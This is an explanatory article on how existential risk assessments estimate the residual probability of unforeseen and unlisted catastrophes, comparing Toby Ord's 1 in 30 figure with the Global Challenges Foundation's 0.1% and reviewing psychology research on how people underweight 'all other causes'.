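# Estimates of unforeseen and unlisted risks in existential risk assessments

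## What is the category of unforeseen and unlisted risks?

An existential risk assessment estimates how likely humanity is to suffer a disaster from which it could never recover. Assessors usually list possible causes, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and asteroid impacts, and give each one a probability over some period, often a century. Any such list may be incomplete, so assessors also have to allow for what it leaves out. The residual is the probability they give, or should give, to catastrophes from causes or routes not on the list.

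An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes three forms: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia. A wider definition includes more possible catastrophes, and so enlarges the residual category of unforeseen and unlisted risks. Pielke (2024) reports in *Global Existential Risks* that the United States Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses a narrow definition, which covers only the potential for human extinction. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value, and what kind of probability an expected-value definition should use.

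Anthropogenic risks arise from human activity, unlike natural risks such as an asteroid impact. The evidence on natural risks is much stronger. Astronomers have plotted the paths of 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites a resulting estimate of a 1 in 120,000 chance that one of that size will hit Earth in the coming century. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of engineered viruses or of machines more intelligent than people, and there is no earlier human extinction to count.

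For most anthropogenic dangers, then, the numbers are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes something rather than how often it has happened. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which brought that term into use, gives the first atomic bomb test as an example. Some people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people had to act on what they knew then. A residual is a subjective probability with especially little evidence behind it, since the assessor cannot examine the risks it covers.

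Bostrom argues that listing causes one by one helps because someone estimating the danger from a particular technology can ask specific questions, such as how hard a defence would be to build or which of two inventions will come first. A list also helps set priorities. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Total existential risk* explains that assessors can compare dangers by their share of the total, assuming that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. Bostrom's "direct" method gives each specific disaster a probability, adds the probabilities up, and subtracts the sum from one to get the chance of success. Unless the list includes a residual for unlisted disasters, this subtraction wrongly counts their probability as part of the chance of success.

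### Where the catch-all came from

Worry about unforeseen risks predates existential risk assessments. The foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) quotes a lecture that H. G. Wells gave in London in 1903, in which he listed pestilence, poison from a comet's tail, new predatory animals and "wrecking madness in the mind of man". Wells argued that nobody could show why such things should not end the human story, but he did not try to estimate how likely they were.

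In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie lists "something-we-know-not-what" twice in his catalogue of dangers, once at the end of the natural disasters and once at the end of the man-made ones. He writes that humanity may well run a severe risk from the man-made version, and that one can say only that it would be "a nasty surprise like the Antarctic ozone hole" and would follow from technological advances.

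His comparison is imperfect because the ozone hole, the standard example of a technological surprise, was partly expected. Before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, the chemists Molina and Rowland had warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* recounts how industry spokespeople and sceptical scientists fought that theory for years, until the discovery of the hole in 1985 proved them wrong.

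Bostrom's 2002 paper made the catch-all a regular item. He sorted existential catastrophes into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (humanity survives but never reaches its potential), "shrieks" (it reaches only a narrow and poor version of that potential) and "whimpers" (what people value slowly disappears). He included "Something unforeseen" in all four lists. "We need a catch-all category," he wrote, because it would be foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk.

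Bostrom ordered the eleven bangs roughly by probability, more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. "Something unforeseen" is seventh, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans unknowingly live, badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered pathogen, and a nanotechnology accident. Physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and comets, and runaway warming rank below it. The catch-all comes last in the other three lists, which may reflect a judgement about its probability or just the habit of putting catch-alls last. Bostrom gave no probability for the catch-all, but he thought any figure below 25% for the total existential risk would be misguided.

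In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) note that engineers already knew the phrase in the 1950s. The Global Challenges Foundation's policy document *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) listed "Unknown Consequences" as one of its twelve risks.

### Four things that "other" can mean

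These writers were not all talking about the same thing. The 2015 report, in a passage quoted by Vice, describes its uncertain risks as a combination of dangers that each look extremely unlikely but together make up a sizeable share of the total. Its examples include a video game so addictive that players die, and animals that experimenters have made more intelligent than humans. These risks are strange but not unknown, since someone has already thought of them.

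An unforeseen risk, strictly, is one that nobody has yet conceived of or described. Any example has to come from the past. Damage to the ozone layer was such a danger from the 1930s, when manufacturers began to sell CFCs, until Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974. For about forty years an assessor could have consulted every expert alive and still left it off the list. (It would probably not have been an existential catastrophe, but nobody could have said that in advance either.)

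An unlisted risk is one that someone has described but the assessor does not estimate separately. Under "Something unforeseen", Bostrom names hazards that do not belong in that category because people had foreseen them and he had left them out as too unlikely, including supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, supervolcanoes and a gradual loss of human fertility. A risk left out of one assessment may be listed in another. Michael Dickens's *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces Ord's 2020 table of estimates, which has separate lines for supervolcanoes and stellar explosions. The table also separates unforeseen anthropogenic risks, at about 1 in 30 over a century, from other anthropogenic risks, two categories that most lists combine.

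An omitted route is a way that a listed danger could cause harm but that the assessment leaves out. Nuclear weapons existed from 1945, and people immediately talked about them ending the world, but, as Dickens recounts, nobody thought of nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. An assessor in 1960 who modelled blast and fallout would have listed nuclear war but missed this effect. The omission was significant, since ÓhÉigeartaigh now considers nuclear winter the mechanism behind the most credible scenarios of global catastrophe from nuclear war.

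Model error is a separate problem, in which an assessment includes both the cause of a catastrophe and the route to it, but the calculation is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. One of their cases is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954. The designers were expert physicists who knew that the stakes were high. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model of the reactions neglected the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

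These distinctions affect where a correction goes. An unforeseen or unlisted risk needs its own entry or a place in the residual, while an omitted route or a model error changes the estimate for an existing entry. An assessor who corrects that estimate and then enlarges the residual for the same reason has counted the problem twice. Model error can also make an estimate too high or too low. Ord and colleagues concede that a flawed argument might overstate the danger, but they argue that when the calculated probability is tiny, almost any correction raises it.

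The category has no sharp boundaries. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic cells whose molecules are mirror images of those in all existing life, and which might therefore evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Where an assessment lists engineered pandemics, mirror bacteria could count as an omitted route to that risk, or equally as an unlisted risk, since a microbe that also kills crops and forests is not much like a pandemic. A listed risk can also include unforeseen ones. In his entry for physics disasters, Bostrom doubts the particular accidents that physicists have imagined, and says he is mainly concerned that they keep discovering strange phenomena, some of which might prove dangerous.

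Broad enough headings can cover every risk, but only by moving the unknown from the residual into the individual categories, where it is harder to see. A commenter on Dickens's essay suggests that few risks may fall wholly outside Ord's categories because some of the categories are so wide, though there could still be new ways for AI, for example, to cause a catastrophe. Dickens tried to write a complete taxonomy and gave up after about a dozen entries. Entries like "global loss of motivation to reproduce" were too coarse to explain where a danger would come from or to support a probability. He expected a sufficiently detailed version to be unmanageably large, which seems right.

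Safety engineers have had a similar argument. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, applies the term "black swan", a surprising extreme event, to three things: events unknown to everyone, events that others know about but the assessor does not, and events the assessor has judged too improbable to consider. Bostrom's supernovae belong in the last group. Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, reply that the term should cover only events unknown to everyone, because the wider usage leads to bad risk management. The same concern applies to existential risk, since assessors can learn what others know by reading more, and calling a risk "unforeseen" gives them an excuse not to.

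Dickens also distinguishes dangers that are already possible but unnoticed from dangers that will become possible only with future technology. Unnoticed present dangers raise the chance of catastrophe now, and people might find them by thinking harder about what could go wrong. Dangers from future technology matter later in the century, and he doubts that present-day thinking would do much to predict them. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that do not yet exist are plausibly the greatest direct risk of human extinction. But a danger that depends on future technology can still be foreseen. The first item on Bostrom's 2002 list was the misuse of self-replicating nanoscale robots, which nobody could build then.

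### The arithmetic of a list with a residual

Suppose an assessor has a probability for each listed cause, p₁, p₂ and so on, and a residual r. If the causes are independent, meaning that whether one strikes has no bearing on whether another does, humanity survives the period only by escaping every one of them. The chance of that is the product of the separate chances of escape, and the total risk is whatever is left:

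total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)(1 − r)

Suppose three invented causes carry risks of 10%, 5% and 2% over a century, and the residual is 3%. The chances of escaping each are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, which multiply to about 0.813, so the total risk is 18.7%. Adding the risks gives 20%, which is too high because it counts twice the futures in which two of the dangers would each have been enough. The gap hardly matters when risks are this small, but it grows quickly as they increase. In a second invented set, with risks of 50%, 40% and 20% and a residual of 10%, the total risk is 78.4%, but the sum is 120%.

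| | Plain sum | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Small risks, no residual | 17% | 16.2% |
| Small risks, with a 3% residual | 20% | 18.7% |
| Large risks, no residual | 110% | 76% |
| Large risks, with a 10% residual | 120% | 78.4% |

A residual therefore adds less to the total than its own probability, and much less when the listed risks are already high. For example, the 10% residual in the last row adds only 2.4 percentage points.

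Leslie declined to combine his separate risks mathematically, arguing that the total could not exceed 100%. Instead, he said he felt inclined to put the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at perhaps as high as 70%. In *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review for Times Higher Education, the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell objected that actuaries routinely combine competing risks of death. Bracewell was right about the mathematics, and the formula actuaries use can never give a total above 100%.

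Bostrom's method of subtracting a plain sum from one is correct if a 10% estimate means the chance that a cause will be the one that actually destroys humanity's potential, since at most one entry on the list can then come true. If 10% is instead the chance that the cause would destroy humanity's potential supposing nothing else did so first, the product formula applies.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A war between great powers could bring both nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens into use, and when dangers tend to occur in the same futures, the total is lower than the formula gives. For the four small risks above, the total could be anything from 10%, if the lesser dangers struck only in futures where the largest did too, to 20%, if no two ever struck together. Combinations can also raise the total. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that many listed hazards are unlikely to wipe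 out the species alone but might do so in sequence, for example if nuclear war left too few resources to deflect an asteroid. If each line covers only what its cause would do alone, neither line includes that sequence, so it belongs in the residual. An assessor can only assume that the residual is itself independent of the listed causes, because its contents are unknown.

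## What numbers have been given for unforeseen risks, and how were they reached?

Few assessors have put a number on unforeseen risks. The best known figure is Toby Ord's 1 in 30, from a table in *The Precipice* that lists his personal estimates for the hundred years from 2020. Michael Aird, who worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, copied the table into a public database of existential risk estimates, which he last updated in May 2020.

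| Cause of existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **All natural risks** | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
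| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| **Total** | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The rows for single causes add up to 19.0%. If the causes are independent, the product formula gives 17.8%, or about 1 in 5.6, which rounds to the 1 in 6 that Ord states. Unforeseen risks make up about 18% of the 19.0% sum, or about 28% together with the "other" row. Without the unforeseen row, the formula gives 15.0%, so including it raises the total by 2.8 percentage points, from roughly 1 in 7 to roughly 1 in 6.

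Ord gives no figure for unforeseen natural risks. He explained why in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He saw no particular sign that people were running out of natural dangers to discover, but he argued that humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries limits the total risk from natural causes, including undiscovered ones. That argument does not apply to technologies that did not exist for most of that time, so the unforeseen row covers only anthropogenic risks.

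### What the "other" row contains

The "other" row covers five dangers that Ord describes but does not estimate separately. Aird lists them in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020): dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, contamination by microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and "our most radical scientific experiments". These are unlisted risks rather than unforeseen ones, so Ord's full residual is the sum of the two rows, 5.3%, or about 1 in 19.

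Aird found both estimates surprisingly high compared with the rest of the table. Ord rates the "other" risks as 20 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the unforeseen ones as 33 times as dangerous. The five "other" risks total 2%, an average of 0.4% each, so Ord must consider at least one of them four or more times as dangerous as nuclear war. Aird guessed that dystopias and nanotechnology accounted for most of the 2%. He did not think the figures were wrong, and said he was not inclined towards higher or lower ones.

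The contents of the residual also depend on how broadly Ord defined his other categories, and the scope of the AI category is unclear. His book concentrates on an AI system that seizes control of the future, but it also mentions a gradual slide into a world run by AI systems and the deliberate misuse of powerful AI. Aird could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes these last two. If it does not, they have no obvious place in the table, since Ord does not name them among the "other" risks and they are not unforeseen.

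### Ord's reasons for 1 in 30

Ord shows how he reached his figures for some of the listed dangers. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%, which multiply to 1 in 1,000. For AI, he multiplied a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. Critics can dispute either factor in these calculations, but Ord gives no such breakdown for his 1 in 30 estimate for unforeseen risks.

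When Wiblin asked Ord how he had arrived at the figure, Ord answered "Very unclear" and split the question into why it was not lower and why it was not higher.

He said his figure for unforeseen risks was not lower because people had discovered so many of the major risks so recently, and forecasters 50 or 100 years earlier would have struggled to name them. Some had tried and "didn't do that well". He concluded that assessors should not assign nearly all of the risk to the dangers they can already see. He still assigned quite a large share to those dangers, which left the unforeseen figure fairly low.

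This argument concerns the share of total risk that comes from unforeseen dangers, so it gives a probability only when combined with estimates for the listed dangers. Ord's listed dangers, including the "other" row, add up to 15.7%. The risk from unforeseen dangers would therefore be 1.7% if they made up a tenth of the total and 15.7% if they made up half. Ord's share of 18% is between a tenth and a half, but nothing he said in the interview favours 18% over 10% or 30%.

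The dependence on the other rows matters most to people who think Ord's estimates in those rows are too high. Aird's database includes much lower estimates from James Fodor, who put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, though he warned readers not to take either number very seriously. Someone could adopt both and keep the rest of Ord's table. If they also keep his 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks, those risks become 58% of the sum, and the two residual rows together become 94%. If they instead keep unforeseen risks at 18% of the sum, as Ord had them, the unforeseen risk falls to about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Ord's reasoning does not settle which they should do. Keeping the 18% share is closer to the way he argued, because it treats the danger from AI and engineered pathogens as a guide to how dangerous new technology tends to be, whereas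 keeping the 1 in 30 treats unforeseen danger as unrelated to those two.

Ord admitted that he had "less ability to defend" not giving a higher figure. In the interview, he suggested one possible reason and his interviewers suggested two others.

Arden Koehler suggested the time limit as an explanation. She said unknown risks would probably dominate over a million years, but the table covers only a hundred. Ord thought that could be right. The explanation is somewhat plausible because a danger that depends on an undiscovered technology needs time to appear, while AI and engineered pathogens are already being developed. But technology can change a great deal in a century.

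Ord's own reason was that humanity might start "getting our act together", which would lower the risk from all causes, even those nobody could name. This fits his total estimate of 1 in 6, which allows for the efforts he expects people to make. He put the risk at about 1 in 3 if people carried on mostly ignoring the dangers. But his reasons for expecting those efforts concerned AI and engineered pandemics, where he thought visible progress and near misses would make people take the danger seriously. A danger nobody has thought of gives less warning, so although better institutions might still reduce the risk from it, there is less reason to expect them to halve it.

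Wiblin suggested that the listed headings already cover most of science, since AI takes in computing, pandemics take in the life sciences and nuclear weapons take in physics. Ord did not say whether he meant the headings that broadly. If he did, 1 in 30 looks high for what remains outside them, but if his estimate for engineered pandemics covers only the kinds of pathogen that people have described, a great deal remains outside.

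Earlier in the conversation, Koehler had raised a more general difficulty with Ord's view that uncertainty usually counts against safety. Ord holds that it takes a long record of harmless experience to show that a risk is low, and he rejected the idea that an assessor should start from a tiny probability and wait for proof of danger. Koehler objected that she was most uncertain about things nobody had thought of, so his approach seemed to need something "to constrain the explosion of concern". Wiblin agreed that it might justify too much concern unless there were also some positive clues of danger. Ord accepted this and said he would worry much less about AI without the specific arguments that it could take control from humans. Nobody can make such specific arguments about unforeseen dangers, so the only clues are general ones, such as how often technology has surprised people before.

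Ord said he had tried to confine his subjective estimates to the table, and did not expect his chapters to compel a reader to accept them. He gave the estimates because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and describe their size only in words. He also observed that a little new evidence could change the large, uncertain estimates most. Evidence about a particular danger does not refine the estimate for unforeseen risks in the usual way, though, because once somebody describes the danger, it is no longer unforeseen and the assessor has to move it to another row.

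### The lower figure of 0.1%

In the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 report on twelve risks to civilisation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the risk from "unknown consequences" over the next hundred years at 0.1%. This is about 33 times lower than Ord's figure, a much larger gap than the factor of three by which Ord thought his estimates might easily be wrong. Pamlin and Armstrong also gave a figure of 5% for a less severe outcome.

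The 0.1% is for "infinite impact". Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, explain this as a collapse of civilisation into great suffering from which it does not recover, or the end of all human life. The 5% is for reaching the "infinite threshold", an impact that could set off a chain of events leading first to collapse and later to infinite impact.

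Infinite impact is close to Ord's existential catastrophe, but its definition does not mention a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives. This difference can explain only part of the gap between the two estimates, because dystopias would have to account for about 97% of Ord's 1 in 30 to explain all of it. If they accounted for half, the rest of his figure would still be about 17 times the estimate for infinite impact.

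Timing may explain some of the remaining difference between the estimates. Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come much later. If a disaster in 2090 made recovery impossible but the final collapse came after Pamlin and Armstrong's hundred years, Ord would count it as a catastrophe this century, while they might count it only as crossing the threshold. Their 5% would then include some events that Ord would call existential catastrophes.

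Ord's 3.3% lies between their two figures, much nearer to the 5%. By their numbers, about one in 50 threshold events leads to infinite impact within the century. If Ord accepted their 5% and kept his own 3.3%, he would have to believe that about two in three such events destroy humanity's potential. So the two assessments could give the same probability of an unforeseen disaster but different chances that civilisation recovers from one.

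The gap would be wider if the two categories covered the same risks. Pamlin and Armstrong's category includes dangers that people cannot yet conceive of, but also some that they can, such as a pollutant that makes everyone sterile, a physics experiment that creates a black hole, and signals that attract hostile aliens. Ord puts aliens and radical experiments in his "other" row. To match the 2015 category, he would have to add part of that row to his 1 in 30, which would raise the ratio above 33.

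The disagreement also extends well beyond unforeseen risks, as the dangers that appear in both assessments show.

| Danger | 2020: existential catastrophe | 2015: infinite impact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 0.0001% | 0.00013% | 0.8 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01% (over 200 years) | 10 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% | 20 |
| Unforeseen or unknown | 3.3% | 0.1% | 33 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 100 |
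| Engineered pandemic or synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% | 333 |
| Supervolcano | 0.01% | 0.00003% | 333 |

Ord's estimates are higher for every risk except asteroids, where astronomers have good data, and the ratio for unforeseen risks is in the middle of the range. Most of the 33-fold gap therefore seems to come from a general difference in how likely the assessors think a disaster is to become permanent, or in how they turn uncertainty into numbers, rather than from a particular disagreement about unforeseen risks.

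Pamlin and Armstrong gave unknown risks more weight, relative to other dangers, than Ord did. Their estimate for AI ranges from 0 to 10%, so a total that includes it can't be calculated. With AI left out of both assessments, unknown consequences make up 74% of their infinite-impact figures, and unforeseen risks make up 37% of Ord's. The 74% is somewhat inflated because Pamlin and Armstrong gave no infinite-impact figure for ecological catastrophe, global system collapse or bad global governance.

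### How Pamlin and Armstrong reached it

Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers placeholder estimates. In their chapter on probabilities, they say they assembled the best existing estimates they could find, which ranged from rigorous calculations for asteroids to "guesstimates by interested experts" for AI. They published the numbers because they thought a lack of numbers might be one reason few people took an interest in these risks.

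They judged each risk on how well people understand the sequence of events leading to it, how much data exist, and what others have estimated. For unknown consequences, they wrote that no data exist and that the only probability estimates are experts' best guesses. They then gave the 5% and the 0.1% "based on available assessments".

Pamlin and Armstrong name one assessment in their note, an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom conducted at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Aird's database has nine estimates of extinction risk from that survey. One is for overall risk and eight are for named causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but none is for unknown causes. A reader could subtract the estimates for named causes from the overall estimate, but Pamlin and Armstrong do not show that calculation, or any other that leads from the survey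 to 0.1%.

Preparation for the report included two workshops in January 2014, one with risk specialists in Oxford and one with people from the financial sector in London. According to Rowe and Beard, the participants discussed which challenges to select, which is a different task from estimating how likely each one is. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) concluded that the report lacked a transparent method for establishing its probabilities.

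Pamlin and Armstrong give two reasons for taking the category seriously. They argue that absurdity is a poor guide to danger, because many of today's risks would have sounded ridiculous to people in the past. They also think model error matters more than the tiny probabilities that experts give to speculative risks. These reasons support an estimate above zero, but don't establish whether it should be 0.1% or 3%. Pamlin and Armstrong mention two ways to limit estimates of the total risk, and so of the unknown part: the apparent absence of alien civilisations, and reasoning from the fact that humans are still here to observe anything. They used neither to calculate their estimate.

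### How rare such figures are

In 2018, Rowe and Beard reviewed published claims about the probability of existential and global catastrophes. Under "Unknown Consequences" they found only Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report. Their search began from three collections of literature, including that report's own bibliography, so they might have missed a figure from another field. The later version by Beard and his colleagues covers 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Its appendix, as Aird quotes it, describes Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate as one for scenarios that currently seem very unlikely but that people may be seriously underestimating. On that reading, the 0.1% is mainly about strange dangers that someone has already described, and of the two figures, only Ord's 1 in 30 is specifically about unforeseen risk.

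Aird's database has the same two sources for this category. It also includes estimates of total risk from several other people, including Martin Rees, who gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, but it has no figure from them for unforeseen causes alone. Fodor disputed Ord's estimates for two named risks, but the database lists no alternative from him to Ord's 1 in 30. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 view of technologies that do not yet exist is a ranking, which could be consistent with Ord's table because the AI row also concerned a technology that nobody had built when Ord wrote it.

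Aird's database lists Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 infinite-impact estimate for an uncertain risk as 0.5%, but they published 0.1%. Aird notes in the same row that he had not properly read the source. The error makes Ord's estimate look only about seven times as high as theirs. Aird also lists 0.5% as their infinite-impact estimate for ecological catastrophe, but they gave that figure only for the infinite threshold.

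The two published figures are also not fully independent. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates or talked at length. Armstrong and Ord were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford when Armstrong worked on the report, and Pamlin and Armstrong thank Ord among those who joined the workshops or gave advice. Such contact would normally bring estimates closer together, which makes the 33-fold difference more striking.

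Beard and colleagues rated the methods for estimating existential risk. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 was the opinion of a single person, a method they scored between low and medium for rigour and very low for its handling of uncertainty. They suggested that the foundation use a structured method, such as the Delphi technique, if it ever revised its report. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers the same questions in two or more rounds. After each round, the organiser circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can then change their answers. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used the technique to put a number on any existential risk. Choosing a panel would be harder for unforeseen risks than for pandemics or asteroids, because no field studies dangers that nobody has thought of.

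## Do forecasters leave enough room for "all other causes"?

Nobody can check Ord's 1 in 30 against a complete list of dangers, because no such list exists. Psychologists have studied an easier version of the problem by taking an event whose main causes people already know, hiding some of those causes, and measuring how much probability people assign to "other".

### The car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can fail, and theirs showed why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause.

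Two smaller groups of students saw trees that lacked three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Students who noticed the gaps should have added the missing branches' share to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for the students and for a group of professional car mechanics.

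| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People moved most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. For instance, students who saw the first pruned tree gave the battery 43%, compared with 26% on the full tree.

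The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. The groups were small, so the difference is only a rough guide. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors and still failed to adjust fully.

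In a second experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues, people who saw a pruned tree also gave the car a lower overall chance of failing. An assessor with a short list of existential risks may therefore underestimate both the risk from unlisted causes and the total risk, and comparing the two would not reveal the mistake.

It would be a mistake to multiply a published residual by two or three because of this experiment. The correct shares in the table come from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from garage records, and nobody measured whether 7.8% was a good estimate of the remaining causes. The shortfall also depended on how much the experimenters removed. The correct share was 3.3 times the students' answer on one pruned tree and 2.7 times on the other.

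The future of humanity also differs from the car in that nobody can remember an unforeseen danger, whereas a mechanic can remember an ignition system that a diagram omits. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unlisted risks than about unforeseen ones.

It is also unclear how much of the shortfall comes from forgetting. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. People may not think of the hidden causes (availability). They may file a missing cause under a visible heading, for example by treating a starter fault as a battery problem (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility).

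The last two would be less serious errors in an existential risk assessment. A forecaster who counts a strange new use of AI under "AI" has still included it, and one who trusts a specialist's list may have good reason to. Forgetting a danger is more serious, because the forecaster then assigns its probability to the wrong dangers or to none.

### Why a detailed description seems likelier

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. In their theory, people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. When someone compares description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is:

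support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

The theory's main assumption is that breaking a description into parts usually increases its support, because people remember cases they had forgotten or picture known cases more vividly. In one experiment, people estimated a 58% chance that a death in the United States is due to natural causes. Others judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

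"All other causes" is a very vague description, so the theory predicts that people will usually give it too little probability. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* with 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50% on average. The other half were also given appendicitis, kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease as separate options. Those three and "none of the above" received 69% in total, although together they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

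People overestimate a specific possibility when its alternatives are several and unspecified, but they don't exaggerate everything they are asked about. In another test, medical students judged either the chance that a heart attack patient would survive a hospital stay or the chance that he would die during it. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. But when specialists in Tel Aviv each judged the chance of one of four possible outcomes for the same patient, from death in hospital to survival beyond ten years, their averages added up to 164%.

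A forecaster who answers separate questions about extinction from AI, nuclear war, and so on is in roughly the same position. The separate probabilities are likely to add up to too much, which leaves too little for all other causes.

The bias affects planners whose work requires them to consider a residual. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people considered a fictional case in which the missing person might have left the search area. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left gave that outcome a higher probability than those who first broke down the possibilities inside the area.

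Examples can also lower an estimate. Later experiments found that people judge a category less likely when its description mentions only improbable members. An "all other causes" category illustrated with hostile aliens and lethal video games might therefore seem less likely than one with no examples. An assessor who wants to correct for forgotten risks needs to break the category into plausible parts, which is possible only for risks that are foreseen but unlisted.

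### The pull towards equal shares

Another bias can make the residual too large. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people faced with a set of categories start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided up, an effect called partition dependence. For example, people tend to start from one half when they consider whether Sunday will be the hottest day next week, because they see two categories, yes and no, but from one seventh when they consider which of the seven days will be hottest.

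Fox and Clemen found the effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis, the field that designs procedures for eliciting probabilities. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* replicated related experiments with 603 people. The results supported the effect but showed that it depended more on context than expected.

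A simple formula shows which way the bias pushes. Suppose a list has n categories, the evidence supports a share p for one of them, and w is the weight a person gives to the equal split. The person's answer is then:

judged share = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p

The pull towards equal shares raises the estimate for any category that should get less than an equal share and lowers it for any that should get more. "Other" on the pruned car tree should have got 46.8%, but it was one of four categories, so the pull was down towards 25%. If a list of seven categories is so thorough that "other" should get only 2%, the pull is up towards 14.3%. A person who gives equal weight to the equal split and the evidence will then answer 8.1%, about four times the correct figure.

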